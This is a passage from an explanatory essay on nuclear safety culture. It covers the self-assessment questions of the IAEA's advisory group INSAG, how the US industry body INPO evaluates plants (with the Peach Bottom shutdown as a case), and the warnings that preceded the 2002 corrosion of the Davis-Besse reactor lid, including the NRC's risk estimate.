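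INSAG intended the questions to help organizations examine themselves, and said they were not a checklist for yes or no answers. It wrote that no list could be complete and no long list would suit every plant. It wanted to provoke thought and invited readers to add their own questions. Its warning about mechanical practice gives another reason not to treat the questions as a checklist, since a plant could answer "yes" when asked whether it has a reporting system even if nobody ever used it.

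INSAG also used the questions to answer the reply it expected from the industry, "But this is what we do already", by asking for particulars. A licensee can easily say that it has a safety policy, so INSAG also asked whether staff could give examples of what the policy means, which someone who has only read it will struggle to do. It asked training staff to cite operating errors that had led them to change a course.

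Many of the other questions are much weaker. INSAG asked whether the board has expertise in nuclear safety and whether its formal meetings include safety on the agenda, both of which a company secretary could easily answer. INSAG set no scores or pass mark, so two assessors could use the same questions at the same plant and reach different conclusions. This matters less when a plant examines itself, but it makes the list a poor basis for comparing or penalizing plants.

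### Questions for governments, regulators and designers

INSAG-4 has 22 entries for governments and regulators. One concerns whether the regulator's budget has kept up with inflation and the growth of the industry, and another whether anyone has interfered unduly in technical matters that affect safety. The Soviet regulator would have had difficulty showing that it was free of such interference, because it had once been a division of the designers' own ministry.

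Other questions concern whether the regulator treats the industry reasonably. INSAG asked how often unclear rules or late decisions had delayed projects or caused lost production, and how many of the regulator's technical experts had practical experience of operating or designing plants. It wanted rules to be clear but not too prescriptive, because licensees have the main responsibility for safety. Relations with licensees were to be open and cooperative, yet formal enough to keep the two sides' responsibilities separate. INSAG did not say how an assessor would recognize the right balance.

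INSAG's list of questions has eight entries each for research and design organizations. It asks researchers whether they have a way to report new information that undermines an earlier safety analysis, where they can appeal if the first report has no effect, and how often anyone has used these routes. At Chernobyl, the ability to appeal would have mattered most, because the designers already knew about the positive scram effect.

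### INSAG-15 and the signs of decline

INSAG returned to the subject in September 2002 in the IAEA's *Key Practical Issues in Strengthening Safety Culture*, or INSAG-15. It kept the 1991 definition and described three stages that organizations typically go through. At first they treat safety as compliance with rules that others impose. Next they set safety goals of their own, though specialists do most of the work. In the third stage, most employees take an active part in improving safety. INSAG thought that most nuclear organizations had reached the second stage and fewer the third. It added that the stages overlap and that one part of an organization may be ahead of another.

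It also described a typical decline, based on a report it had published in 1999. Good results and outside praise make people at a plant overconfident. Minor events begin to occur, but staff do not study them properly and managers postpone improvements. As events become more frequent and more serious, managers still regard them as isolated cases and reject the findings of their own auditors. Later they dismiss outside critics as biased, and the people meant to oversee the plant become afraid to speak. Finally the problems are obvious to everyone, and the company usually has to replace the management and pay for a large recovery programme. INSAG wanted plants to recognize the decline before managers began rejecting their auditors' findings, or soon afterwards at the latest. It named no plants that had followed this course, so readers cannot tell how typical the pattern is.

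Early signs of decline are hard to interpret. INSAG wanted staff to report near misses, which usually outnumber events with real consequences by at least ten to one, and it warned regulators that a plant with an improving reporting culture may report more failures. But an increase in minor events is also a sign of decline, so an assessor who sees a rising count would need to know whether more events are happening or staff are just more willing to report them. INSAG cautioned that indicators of safety culture are difficult to measure reliably and should not be given too much weight.

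INSAG-15 has its own appendix of 108 questions, arranged by rank from the boardroom to the shop floor. Readers ask themselves these questions, many of which are about a specific recent occasion. Chief executives ask what they did last week to show their commitment to safety, and whether their first question after an unexpected shutdown was about safety or about when the plant would be running again. These questions are harder to answer vaguely than most of the 1991 ones, although often no one else can confirm the answer.

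### From advice to requirement

INSAG's reports are advice, but in 2006 the IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles* required organizations to build safety culture into their management systems, in a passage that Haage, an IAEA specialist, quotes in a presentation. The definition barely changed. IAEA (2016) slides show that the agency's 2007 glossary replaced "nuclear plant safety issues" with "protection and safety issues", so the wording no longer referred only to nuclear plants.

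The current requirements are in the IAEA's *Leadership and Management for Safety* (2016), known as GSR Part 2. Everyone in an organization, from senior managers down, "shall foster a strong safety culture". Senior managers must also commission regular assessments of it, use recognized experts, and communicate the results at all levels. INSAG had written in 2002 that safety culture "cannot be directly regulated". The requirements do not entirely overcome that difficulty, because a regulator can easily check that an assessment took place but will find it much harder to check that the culture is strong.

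In May 2026 the IAEA issued a new guide to meeting these requirements, *Leadership, Management and Culture for Safety* (2026), to replace one from 2006. In the guide's August 2025 draft, the IAEA recommended combining several methods, such as surveys, interviews, observation, focus groups and document reviews, to assess every level and function of the organization. It also warned managers to make sure that performance indicators do not discourage safe behaviour.

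An appendix to the draft described a strong safety culture in ten traits and 43 attributes, much as INPO's list does. The IAEA had based it on a 2020 model meant to bring different countries' frameworks closer together, and said that this model, too, was not a checklist. Japan objected that the appendix only explained what safety culture consists of and gave no recommendations for putting it into practice. It also pointed out that the 2020 model was a working document, and that IAEA drafting rules do not allow a standard to cite one. In November 2025 the IAEA agreed to move the traits to an annex, which under its rules is only supplementary information, while an appendix has the same status as the main text.

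## INPO: how US plant owners inspect one another

By the time INSAG published its list of questions in 1991, US plant owners had been inspecting one another through INPO for about ten years. INPO's teams visit every nuclear plant in the country, rate it, and tell its chief executive what is wrong.

### Three Mile Island and the Kemeny Commission

Early on 28 March 1979, at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically seconds later. A relief valve had opened and stuck, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the water, but the operators, misled by their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and throttled the pumps back. Heat from radioactive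 decay then melted about half the core. Some radioactive gas escaped. *Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) puts the cost of the damage, clean-up and lawsuits in the billions of dollars.

Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had stuck open in the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was at low power and its core was not damaged, but nobody passed the lesson on to the crew at Three Mile Island.

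President Jimmy Carter appointed a 12-member commission to investigate, chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* said that if the companies the commission had examined were typical, the industry "must dramatically change its attitudes toward safety and regulations". It called for strict standards from the regulator but warned that meeting regulations does not guarantee safety, so the industry also had to set and police "its own standards of excellence". This was close to what INSAG would call safety culture seven years later.

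The utilities set up INPO in 1979 without a federal order, and the commission noted that INPO might be suited to setting standards and carrying out independent evaluations (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026). By the end of 1980, every US utility running or building a nuclear plant had joined. By 1985, according to David and colleagues, INPO had more than 400 employees and an annual budget of $44 million.

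### One accident, many owners

*Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 book about INPO, explains why competitors would submit to inspection by one another. By his account, the industry's leaders had come to believe that an accident at any plant could ruin them all.

INPO now has 22 members. Suppose they were all the same size and a serious accident at one plant would lead the government to close the rest. A company that skimped on maintenance would keep all the money it saved, but the other 21 would bear about 95 per cent of the losses if its plant had an accident. They could not protect themselves just by running their own plants well. Each would therefore have good reason to want the careless company inspected, and to accept inspection in return.

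Under the US Price-Anderson Act, if an accident causes more damage to the public than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other large reactors have to help pay for it.

Neither Three Mile Island nor Fukushima closed the rest of the US fleet. But E&E News points out that Fukushima halted a revival of nuclear power that many had expected in the United States, and spurred Germany to phase its plants out. Owners were therefore reasonable to fear that an accident at one plant would hurt them all, even if it was an exaggeration to think it would close every plant. This fear also gives them a motive to keep bad news private, since the public may judge all of them by the worst plant.

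Operators formed WANO after Chernobyl for the same reason. It has a regional centre in Atlanta, where INPO has its headquarters, and the two organisations work together on plants in Canada, Mexico, Romania, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and China. Politics has affected WANO despite the idea that operators share a common fate. Several utilities moved from its Moscow centre to its Paris one because of the war between Russia and Ukraine, an INPO executive says in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026).

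### From the plant visit to the chief executives' meeting

INPO does not publish its evaluations, but one set of documents shows how they worked in the 1980s. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to a board committee at the Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Austin (1988), writing for the company, forwarded the letter to the NRC with INPO's working notes attached.

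An evaluation began with a list of performance objectives. One was that managers and supervisors should monitor the station's activities and use what they learned to improve its operation. Evaluators watched people at work, wrote down what they saw, and compared it with the objectives. Where the plant fell short, they wrote a finding and a recommendation. The notes on Peach Bottom's operations list two peer evaluators, people who normally work at other plants, alongside INPO's own evaluator. At an exit meeting, the team presented its findings to the company's chief executive. INPO also compared the findings with those from earlier visits to see which problems had come back.

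Peer evaluators know how other plants do the same job, so local staff cannot easily claim that everyone does it their way. Evaluators also take good ideas back to their own plants. But staff expect the visit and can prepare for it, and the evaluators may be lenient because they know that people from other plants will one day evaluate theirs.

INPO then gave the plant a single overall rating from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst, which was hard for an executive to explain away. Pate asked to deliver Peach Bottom's rating to the chief executive in private. After a poor rating, INPO scheduled the next evaluation sooner and made shorter "progress check" visits in between.

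Ratings gained much of their force from a yearly conference for senior executives. At a closed session there, chief executives see a ranking of their plants from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power*. An executive who has heard only reassuring reports from his staff can learn in front of his peers that his plant is near the bottom. But the ranking only compares plants with one another, so a good plant can come last, and the best plant may still share a weakness with all the others.

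INPO now also watches plants between visits. Jeff Place, the executive Gallier interviewed, said that all stations report the same data, from the performance of individual components to the number of events, and that INPO sorts the stations into four categories by how much attention they need. Just under 70 per cent are in the category that needs the least, and INPO wants 90 per cent there by 2030. A drawback of this target is that INPO itself decides which category each station belongs in.

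### Training, event reports, insurance and secrecy

INPO also accredits the utilities' training programmes. Five members of the National Nuclear Accrediting Board consider each case, and three of them must come from outside the nuclear utilities. Every six years they decide whether to renew the accreditation. The NRC checks the process annually and accepts accreditation as a way of meeting its own training rule, so accreditation is the only part of INPO's work directly linked to regulation.

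US utilities greatly expanded training after Three Mile Island. They had 12 full-scale control room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988, and their training staff grew eightfold while the number of operating plants rose by 66 per cent (David and colleagues). Accreditation can show that a course is sound, but graduates may still behave differently on a night shift than they did in the simulator.

The exchange of operating experience addresses the failure that linked Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island in the 1970s. INPO collects reports of events, looks for patterns, and sends plants its own reports with recommendations. The weak point is that plants may not use what they receive. After operators at Peach Bottom mishandled control rods in March 1986, Pate complained to the company's two top executives that the company had not trained the operators on similar events at other plants.

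INPO cannot fine a company, but a poor evaluation can cost the company money through its insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, covered Philadelphia Electric on the condition that INPO send it every evaluation of the company's reactors. The company told INPO to do so in November 1984. The insurer was therefore entitled to the reports on Peach Bottom's decline, but Pate's chronology of the case records no action by the insurer before the NRC closed the plant.

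INPO marked its letters to Philadelphia Electric "private and confidential". Secrecy encourages staff to speak frankly to evaluators, and executives to accept criticism that they might otherwise contest line by line. It also means that people living near a plant with the lowest rating do not know its rating, and that outsiders cannot easily check whether INPO's ratings predict anything.

### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1989

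Pate's letter, which he wrote after the plant had closed, summarizes four evaluations.

| INPO evaluation | What INPO told Philadelphia Electric |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | Performance was declining. Managers were unwilling to correct staff, and plant managers expected head office to undermine them if they enforced high standards |
| December 1985 | Rating 5. Standards were "unacceptably low", and old problems in operations, maintenance and radiation protection persisted |
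| October 1986 | Rating 4. Some areas had improved, but poor supervision of operators had contributed to many events |
| September 1987, after the shutdown | Rating 5. Many of the problems from the three earlier visits were still there |

After the first of these visits, INPO used the word "culture" with the company's two top executives, two years before the Chernobyl report introduced "safety culture". For the second visit, INPO listed 431 shortfalls, 141 of which involved staff performance, according to the *peach bottom chronology* by Three Mile Island Alert, a local campaign group.

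The NRC had noticed too. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 for repeated errors by licensed operators and wrote of their "generally complacent attitude". The company produced an improvement plan in 1985 and a broader one in 1986. Late that year it hired six engineers from General Electric to work shifts with the operators and make the control room more professional.

On 24 March 1987 the NRC received a report that operators were sleeping on duty. A week later it ordered Unit 3 to shut down within 36 hours. Unit 2 was already out of service for refuelling. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) gives its initial findings. For at least five months, one or more of the control room staff had at times slept or otherwise neglected their duties, especially between 11 pm and 7 am. Shift supervisors and more senior managers either knew and condoned this or should have known.

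The General Electric engineers had first complained about the operators to the company's management, without success, and then reported them to the NRC. Other people interviewed in the company's internal investigation described video games, rubber-band fights, and one occasion when everybody in the control room was asleep. These were allegations, though the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reports NRC testimony that three of the four people running the plant had been asleep at the same time at least twice.

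INPO had correctly identified weak supervision, but Pate's chronology gives no indication that INPO's teams had discovered the sleeping. The NRC also learned of it from someone else, even though it had inspectors based at the plant.

After the shutdown, INPO and the company's executives argued about how far up the problem went. The executives blamed the plant, arguing that head office could hardly be at fault when their other nuclear station, Limerick, was doing well. Pate replied that new plants built by experienced utilities had all done well recently, because the utilities staffed them with people who had proved themselves elsewhere. He thought Peach Bottom was a better guide to how head office worked.

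In September 1987, the chief operating officer told Pate that a consulting firm had studied the question and found that the problems were limited to Peach Bottom. The next day, the consulting firm's president told Pate that the problems originated at head office, and that he had clearly told the company so weeks earlier.

In October the chief executive asked INPO's team, in effect, why it was telling him about all these problems when he had just reorganized. In December the company refused to let INPO see the internal investigation. Pate called to insist that a safety organization had an inherent right to the facts. After a long argument, the chief operating officer let one INPO manager read the papers.

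INPO took its case past the executives to the company's board. Pate had briefed a committee of the board in August 1987 and met some of its members again in December. In a letter of January 1988, he told them that the company had had ample warning and that its habit of playing down problems came "from the top down". Operators and plant managers had lost their jobs, but apparently nobody at head office had been held responsible. He warned that operators around the country would conclude that the company had made scapegoats of the shift crews. Pate wanted the board to hire enough outsiders to change the company. He also asked the company to send his letter to its insurer, to Peach Bottom's co-owners and to the chairman of the NRC.

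Two and a half weeks later, Austin told the NRC that the chief executive, the chief operating officer and the senior nuclear managers accepted full responsibility. Both top executives left the company that year. After further changes, the NRC's commissioners voted in April 1989 to allow a restart. By then the shutdown had cost Philadelphia Electric about $250 million. Unit 2 stayed shut until May and Unit 3 until December, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*.

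### Peer pressure and the power to close a plant

When the NRC shut down Peach Bottom, INPO had been warning the plant's owner for more than two years. The company had responded with plans and reorganizations, and the executives who most needed to feel embarrassed reacted worst to criticism.

Criticism from the NRC alone did no better. Before 1987 the agency had tried critical reports, a fine, and a private meeting between its chairman and the company's chief executive. The order to close Peach Bottom had more effect because the company then had to satisfy the NRC before it could sell electricity from the plant again. Even so, the NRC recorded that the company's first response did not acknowledge how deep the problems went, and that it gave a comprehensive response only after "considerable prodding" from the NRC and other outside organizations.

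INPO was one of those organizations, and it could do things that a regulator would find difficult, such as telling directors, with the authority of people who ran similar companies, that their executives were the problem. Place told Gallier that INPO still works in areas that the NRC usually leaves alone, including how head offices perform. But the plant was already shut when INPO put pressure on the board, and Pate strengthened that pressure by involving the insurer, the co-owners and the regulator, which all had legal or financial power over the company.

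Peach Bottom is not a fair sample of INPO's work, because INPO's failures are easier to find than its successes. When it persuades a chief executive to fix a plant quietly, the record stays confidential. But the case shows that a determined management could hold out against its peers for years, and that holding out would have been easier without the threat of closure.

It also raises a problem that INPO did not resolve. Pate thought the company was surrounding its managers with too many outside monitors, who would weaken the managers' authority and let them avoid responsibility. He noted that the operators had resented the General Electric engineers and had probably behaved worse because of them. Yet those engineers, who were also outside monitors, were the people who reported what was going on.

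Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, told E&E News in 2026 that INPO's reviews were far more intrusive than anything the NRC does. He has defended plans for fewer NRC inspections partly by arguing that the industry's own safety culture is very strong. This is a reason to avoid duplicating INPO's work, but Peach Bottom suggests that peer review cannot fully replace a regulator that is ready to act on what it finds.

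### Fewer scrams, and several explanations

US reactors began to run much more smoothly in the decade after INPO's creation. David and colleagues measured the change at 47 plants that were operating before 1976. They studied 5,349 periods of continuous running between 1976 and 1991 to estimate how likely a running reactor was to stop unexpectedly. Most such stops begin with a scram, which puts heavy stress on equipment and can cause other parts to fail.

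A simple count of stops would be misleading, because reactors are more likely to stop soon after starting up, after long repairs, and in their first year. The study therefore used a proportional hazards model, *h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*a* + *bx*), where *h*(*t*) is the risk of an unplanned stop after the reactor has been running for time *t*, and *h*₀(*t*) is a baseline curve common to all plants. The effect of a particular plant in a particular period is *a*, and *bx* adjusts for circumstances such as the time since the last refuelling. Comparing a plant's values of *a* across periods shows how much its risk changed after this adjustment.

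| | 1976–79 | 1980–85 | 1986–91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk of an unplanned stop, compared with 1976–79 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Average period of continuous running, in days | 26 | 33 | 53 |
| Share of all stops due to operator error | 9.9% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| Unplanned stops that began with a scram, per plant per year (calculated from the study's counts) | about 5.4 | about 3.7 | about 1.8 |

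Most of the improvement in risk came after 1985, and plants that had started out badly improved the most. No plant got significantly worse. Peach Bottom's two reactors hardly improved, and in 1986–91 each still had nearly twice the average risk. This fits INPO's low opinion of the plant, although the reactors were shut for much of that period.

The study does not isolate INPO's contribution. After 1979 the NRC required changes to control rooms and more training, stepped up its inspections, and demanded more detailed reports of abnormal events. In the late 1980s it kept several plants shut for years. State regulators became more willing to stop utilities from passing operating costs on to customers, which made a badly run plant more expensive for its owners. Staff also gained experience. Every US nuclear utility belonged to INPO, so there were no US plants outside it for comparison. David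 and colleagues described the NRC as leading the safety effort.

Other studies have different limitations. E&E News cites MIT research as showing that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The research appears to be Humera Khan's master's thesis, *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations* (1998), which joined a computer simulation of how information flows through the industry to an existing model of a utility. A simulation can show that INPO's methods could plausibly have this effect, but its results depend on the links the modeller builds in. Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews and judged self-regulation a success. Interviews are good evidence of how executives experienced the pressure, but weaker evidence of how much safer it made their plants.

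Owners also have a financial reason to prevent scrams, with or without encouragement from INPO. Place told E&E News that recovering from even a simple scram costs roughly $10 million. Owners are harder to sway through peer pressure when safety means closing a plant that appears to be running well, and INPO failed to catch the hole growing in Davis-Besse's reactor lid before workers found it in 2002.

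### Reactor start-ups outside INPO

INPO membership is voluntary, but according to INPO, every organization licensed to operate or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has been a member continuously. In 2026 a new group of companies, developing advanced reactors under a Department of Energy pilot programme, put that record in doubt. The programme aimed to sustain chain reactions in the reactors by 4 July. In April, E&E News reported that only one of the nine companies, Natura Resources, had joined even INPO's programme for suppliers, a looser arrangement than membership.

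INPO repeated its founders' argument, with Place warning of "the risk to the entire industry" if the nuclear community did not come together. He added that following INPO's practices tends to lower a plant's costs. He also disputed that newcomers in general were staying away. Eleven reactor vendors were in the supplier programme, INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies, and it was in early talks with another five.

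No start-up quoted by E&E News rejected INPO outright. Oklo hoped to join the supplier programme within the year, and Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might take part. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit fully, because INPO's model needed adapting to smaller reactors and the NRC had not yet decided how to oversee commercial microreactors. Aalo would use INPO's best practices in the meantime. Four companies did not reply or did not answer the question. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, thought newcomers were more likely to see INPO as red tape because they had not experienced its benefits.

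Aalo has a reasonable point about size. INPO developed its methods at large stations with hundreds of staff, and a small reactor contains less fuel and produces less decay heat. Start-ups also want to keep their designs from competitors, and INPO's system depends on sharing. But after an accident, the public may not distinguish a microreactor from a large plant. The utilities would then suffer for an accident they had no part in, while a start-up with no other reactors would have much less to lose. The argument about hostages is therefore more persuasive to INPO's existing members than to the companies it wants to recruit.

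The pilot programme also complicates the link with the regulator, because its reactors operate under Department of Energy authorization instead of an NRC licence. Place told Gallier in January 2026 that INPO had not decided what role to play there.

On 21 July TerraPower announced that it had joined INPO as an operating member, the first advanced reactor company to do so. Nuclear News reports that the company joined to support a sodium-cooled reactor it is building in Wyoming under an NRC permit. TerraPower was already in the supplier programme in April and is not one of the nine pilot companies, so its decision did not settle the dispute.

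POWER Magazine's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (November 2026) reported that five new reactor designs had achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction since June. Insurers may eventually persuade the companies that INPO cannot persuade, because they consult INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

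## Davis-Besse, 2002: a hole in the reactor lid and the warnings before it

Unlike Peach Bottom, which had a poor reputation with both INPO and the NRC for years before it closed, Davis-Besse, on Lake Erie about 20 miles east of Toledo, had a good one. The NRC considered its owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer in the late 1990s. In April 2000 the agency introduced the Reactor Oversight Process, its system for inspecting and rating operating reactors, and for the next two years it gave the plant only green ratings, the best of four colours. In early March 2002, repair workers found that acid had eaten a pineapple-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid.

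The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, called the Davis-Besse incident the most serious safety issue in the US industry since Three Mile Island. Its 2004 report, *Nuclear Regulation*, covers the NRC's role. The plant's own record is in the *Root Cause Analysis Report* that FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary, FENOC, sent to the NRC in April 2002.

### How acid ate through the lid

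The lid was a steel dome 18 feet across and more than six inches thick. It held in water at about 318°C and nearly 150 times atmospheric pressure. Sixty-nine metal tubes, called nozzles, passed through the lid, most of them for the machinery that moves the control rods. A layer of stainless steel about three-tenths of an inch thick lined the underside. The water contained boric acid because boron absorbs neutrons, which helps operators control the reaction.

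According to FENOC's reconstruction, a crack started in nozzle 3, near the centre of the lid, in about 1990. The nickel alloy in these nozzles can crack under stress in hot reactor water. The crack grew slowly and broke through the nozzle wall between 1994 and 1996. At first so little water escaped that it all turned to steam at once, leaving dry boric acid, which barely corrodes hot steel. Nozzles at other plants had leaked like this without serious damage.

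As the crack lengthened, more water came out than the surrounding metal could boil away. Boiling also cooled the metal, so a patch of the lid stayed wet. The water that evaporated left its acid behind, making the remaining liquid more concentrated. Once air could reach it, this liquid corroded the steel at about two inches a year on average, and perhaps four towards the end. It ran downhill from the nozzle and made a hole nearly seven inches long and up to five wide. The hole stopped deepening at the stainless liner, which boric acid does not corrode. By then about 35 pounds of steel had been lost. FENOC was confident about the first and last stages but considered its account of the steps in between only likely.

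Workers found the hole by accident during a shutdown that began on 16 February 2002 to refuel the plant and inspect the nozzles. Inspectors had found cracks in five nozzles, three of which had leaked. The NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) describes what followed. On 6 March workers stopped repairing nozzle 3 because their equipment was behaving oddly. As they removed the equipment, the nozzle tipped over and came to rest against its neighbour, though sound steel would have held it upright. Two days later, after clearing away the deposits, they saw the hole.

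For some time the liner alone had been holding in the reactor's water at that spot. It was designed to resist corrosion, not pressure, and it had bulged slightly and begun to crack. If it had burst, water would have escaped through the top of the vessel, and the emergency systems would have had to keep the fuel cool. FirstEnergy had estimated the chance of core damage after a break of roughly that size at about 1 in 370. Much of that risk was that operators would fail to line up and start the right pumps.

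FENOC wrote in April 2002 that it would not have expected the lid to fail in the condition workers found it in. In May 2004 the NRC published a preliminary estimate that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months. The agency warned that it knew little about how fast the corrosion and the cracks in the liner would have grown. The low end of the estimate falls in mid-April 2002, about two weeks after FirstEnergy had originally planned to shut the plant down.

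### Ten years of deposits

Staff at Davis-Besse were used to seeing boric acid on the lid. A bolted joint, or flange, connected each control rod mechanism to its nozzle, and the gaskets in these joints had leaked for years. The acid dripped through the insulation onto the lid below. White deposits therefore had a familiar explanation, as did the low gauge reading at imaginary plant A.

The explanation was hard to check. The insulation sat only about two inches above the top of the dome, and staff had to push a camera on a pole through small openings, which they called mouse holes, around the edge. The curve of the dome hid the centre, where nozzle 3 was. FENOC thought the camera's view may have misled inspectors into believing they had seen the top of the lid when they were one or two nozzles short of it.

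In the early 1990s, several plants with reactors from the same maker, Babcock & Wilcox, began cutting larger openings. Davis-Besse put this off for more than a decade, primarily because of cost, according to GAO. FENOC gave another reason, which was that staff thought their plant was too young for its nozzles to crack and expected cracks to appear at older plants first. They scheduled the work for 2002, then cancelled it because the company planned to replace the whole lid at the following refuelling.

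| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Boric acid flows out of the mouse holes, and 21 flanges leak | Staff repair 15 of the flanges |
| 1993 | Some deposits on the nozzles are reddish brown | Staff wash the lid but cannot check the result, because it is already back on the vessel |
| 1996 | White powder lies on the lid, and the camera cannot reach the centre | Engineers endorse cutting larger openings, but the company does not cut them |
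| 1998 | Rust-coloured acid flows out on one side, and fist-sized clumps lie on the lid | Staff vacuum up what they can reach |
| Late 1998 to May 2001 | Boric acid clogs the coolers that chill the air around the reactor | Staff clean them 28 times |
| 1999 | Air filters turn brown, and a laboratory finds rust on them | Staff look for a leak and run extra filters for about two months |
| April 2000 | Hard, red deposits partly block the mouse holes | Staff wash off some of the deposits and restart the reactor |
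| Spring 2001 | Workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina find cracks running around nozzles | Davis-Besse begins planning for a cracked nozzle |
| November 2001 | The air filters clog about every other day | Staff keep replacing them |

Staff had reasons for what they did at each step. In 1998 a relief valve was leaking, which hid the smaller leak from the lid. Staff cleaned the coolers 17 times in about six months, then dealt with the valve in May 1999. But they had to clean the coolers again in June and July, and the cleanings resumed after the 2000 refuelling. GAO found that by then the company was treating them as routine maintenance.

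The laboratory had identified the rust as iron oxide, and a second firm thought a steam leak had probably produced the particles because they were so fine. Staff searched for the source in 1999 and 2000 and settled on leaking flanges, especially the one on nozzle 31. Leaking flanges could explain the acid but not the iron.

The NRC's leak limit also made the problem look small. It allowed a plant to lose up to one gallon a minute from unidentified leaks. Davis-Besse's unidentified leaks were about 0.06 gallons a minute or less before mid-1998 and between 0.15 and 0.25 after the valve repair. FENOC later calculated that the leak beside the hole had been about 0.025 gallons a minute, or 36 gallons a day. Plants estimate unidentified leaks by comparing the water they expect to have with the water they can account for, and the result varies so much from day to day that it can be negative.

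The refuelling of April 2000 was the best chance to find the damage. The engineer in charge of cleaning the lid was fairly new to the plant. His team expected the job to take 30 hours of labour, but it took 282, and they received 16 times the radiation dose planners had estimated. He stopped with acid still on the lid because the lid was due back on the vessel during the next shift, and the shutdown managers agreed. Nobody assessed in writing whether it was safe to leave the acid there.

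Staff had entered the deposits in the corrective action program, the plant's system for recording, ranking and fixing problems and looking for trends. They ranked both entries "routine" and closed one with a statement that they had removed the accumulated deposits and seen no damage to the lid, so anyone who read the file later would have had no reason to worry.

A FirstEnergy official told investigators he had shown one of the NRC's two resident inspectors a report with photographs of the rusty lid. The inspector did not recall seeing them but did not dispute the official's account. He said he would not have thought the condition significant at the time and would have assumed the company would clean the lid before restarting. The second inspector gave much the same answer.

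### The NRC agrees to wait

The NRC was worried by cracks at Oconee that ran around the nozzles. A crack along a nozzle lets water leak out, but one that runs far enough around it can break the nozzle off, and the pressure would then shoot it out of the lid. In August 2001 the agency asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. All of these plants promised to inspect by then, except Davis-Besse and one reactor at the D.C. Cook plant. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it refuelled Davis-Besse in the spring.

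NRC staff had strong reasons to suspect a leak. The six other reactors that Babcock & Wilcox built all had cracked nozzles and leaks, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. The plant's licence allowed no leakage through the vessel, but the agency decided it needed direct proof of a leak before it could order a shutdown on that ground. GAO called this a Catch-22 because nobody could get the proof without shutting the reactor down.

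The NRC had no guidance for such a decision, so staff used a test meant for changes to a plant's licence. The test's five principles were that the plant should meet the inspection rules, keep its defence in depth, keep its safety margins, add little to the risk of core damage, and monitor the part in question. In September staff concluded that Davis-Besse met only the first, and they later doubted that too.

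NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down by the end of December. The NRC had ordered an operating plant to close only once before, at Peach Bottom. In late November it told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to change the NRC's mind. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February instead of 31 March, to run the reactor about 4°C cooler, and to assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle broke off. The NRC accepted within days.

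One NRC official called the company's measures "window dressing", because such a small drop in temperature would hardly slow a crack in seven weeks. Staff did think the operator mattered, but they later learned that FirstEnergy planned to assign the duty to someone who already had other work. Some staff were uneasy about letting the plant keep running, but none told managers that a nozzle was likely to break off.

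### The risk estimate

The NRC also had a number to consider. It estimated the chance that a cracked nozzle would cause a serious leak at Davis-Besse, then multiplied this by FirstEnergy's figure for the chance that such a leak would damage the core:

(2 × 10⁻² per year) × (2.7 × 10⁻³) = 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year

A 1 in 50 chance of the leak each year and a 1 in 370 chance of core damage after it gave a core damage risk of about 1 in 18,500 (5.4 × 10⁻⁵) a year. This was about as large as the risk from all other causes together, which earlier studies of the plant had put at between 4 × 10⁻⁵ and 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ a year. Under the guidance that staff were using, the NRC would not normally approve a change that added 1 × 10⁻⁵ or more a year, and the estimate was more than five times that.

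Officials replied that the plant would run for only seven more weeks. The NRC did not produce its written evaluation until December 2002. In it, the agency put the added risk for those seven weeks at 5 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 200,000. (Seven weeks' share of the annual figure is nearer 7 × 10⁻⁶.) But GAO pointed to separate NRC guidance on relaxing a plant's operating limits, under which anything above 5 × 10⁻⁷ was too high. Officials also said they had accepted higher risks elsewhere. They later disputed that 5 × 10⁻⁶ was the figure they had used, but GAO found nothing in the agency's files to support their claim.

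FirstEnergy calculated a much lower risk of a broken nozzle, about 2.6 × 10⁻³ a year. Multiplied by the same 1 in 370, this gives about 7 × 10⁻⁶, which is below the guideline. The company had left out the four nozzles at the centre of the lid because an analysis suggested that they could not develop the dangerous kind of crack. All three leaking nozzles, including number 3, turned out to be among these four.

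Three engineering professors reviewed the NRC's calculation for GAO. Their main objection was that it covered only nozzles breaking off and ignored corrosion of the lid, so it understated the risk. NRC staff also hadn't estimated the uncertainty, which the professors thought was large enough to put the result's usefulness in doubt. They still concluded that a proper analysis would have clearly supported a prompt shutdown. That conclusion is probably too confident, because such an analysis would have had to assume a corrosion rate that hardly anyone at the NRC thought possible on a hot lid.

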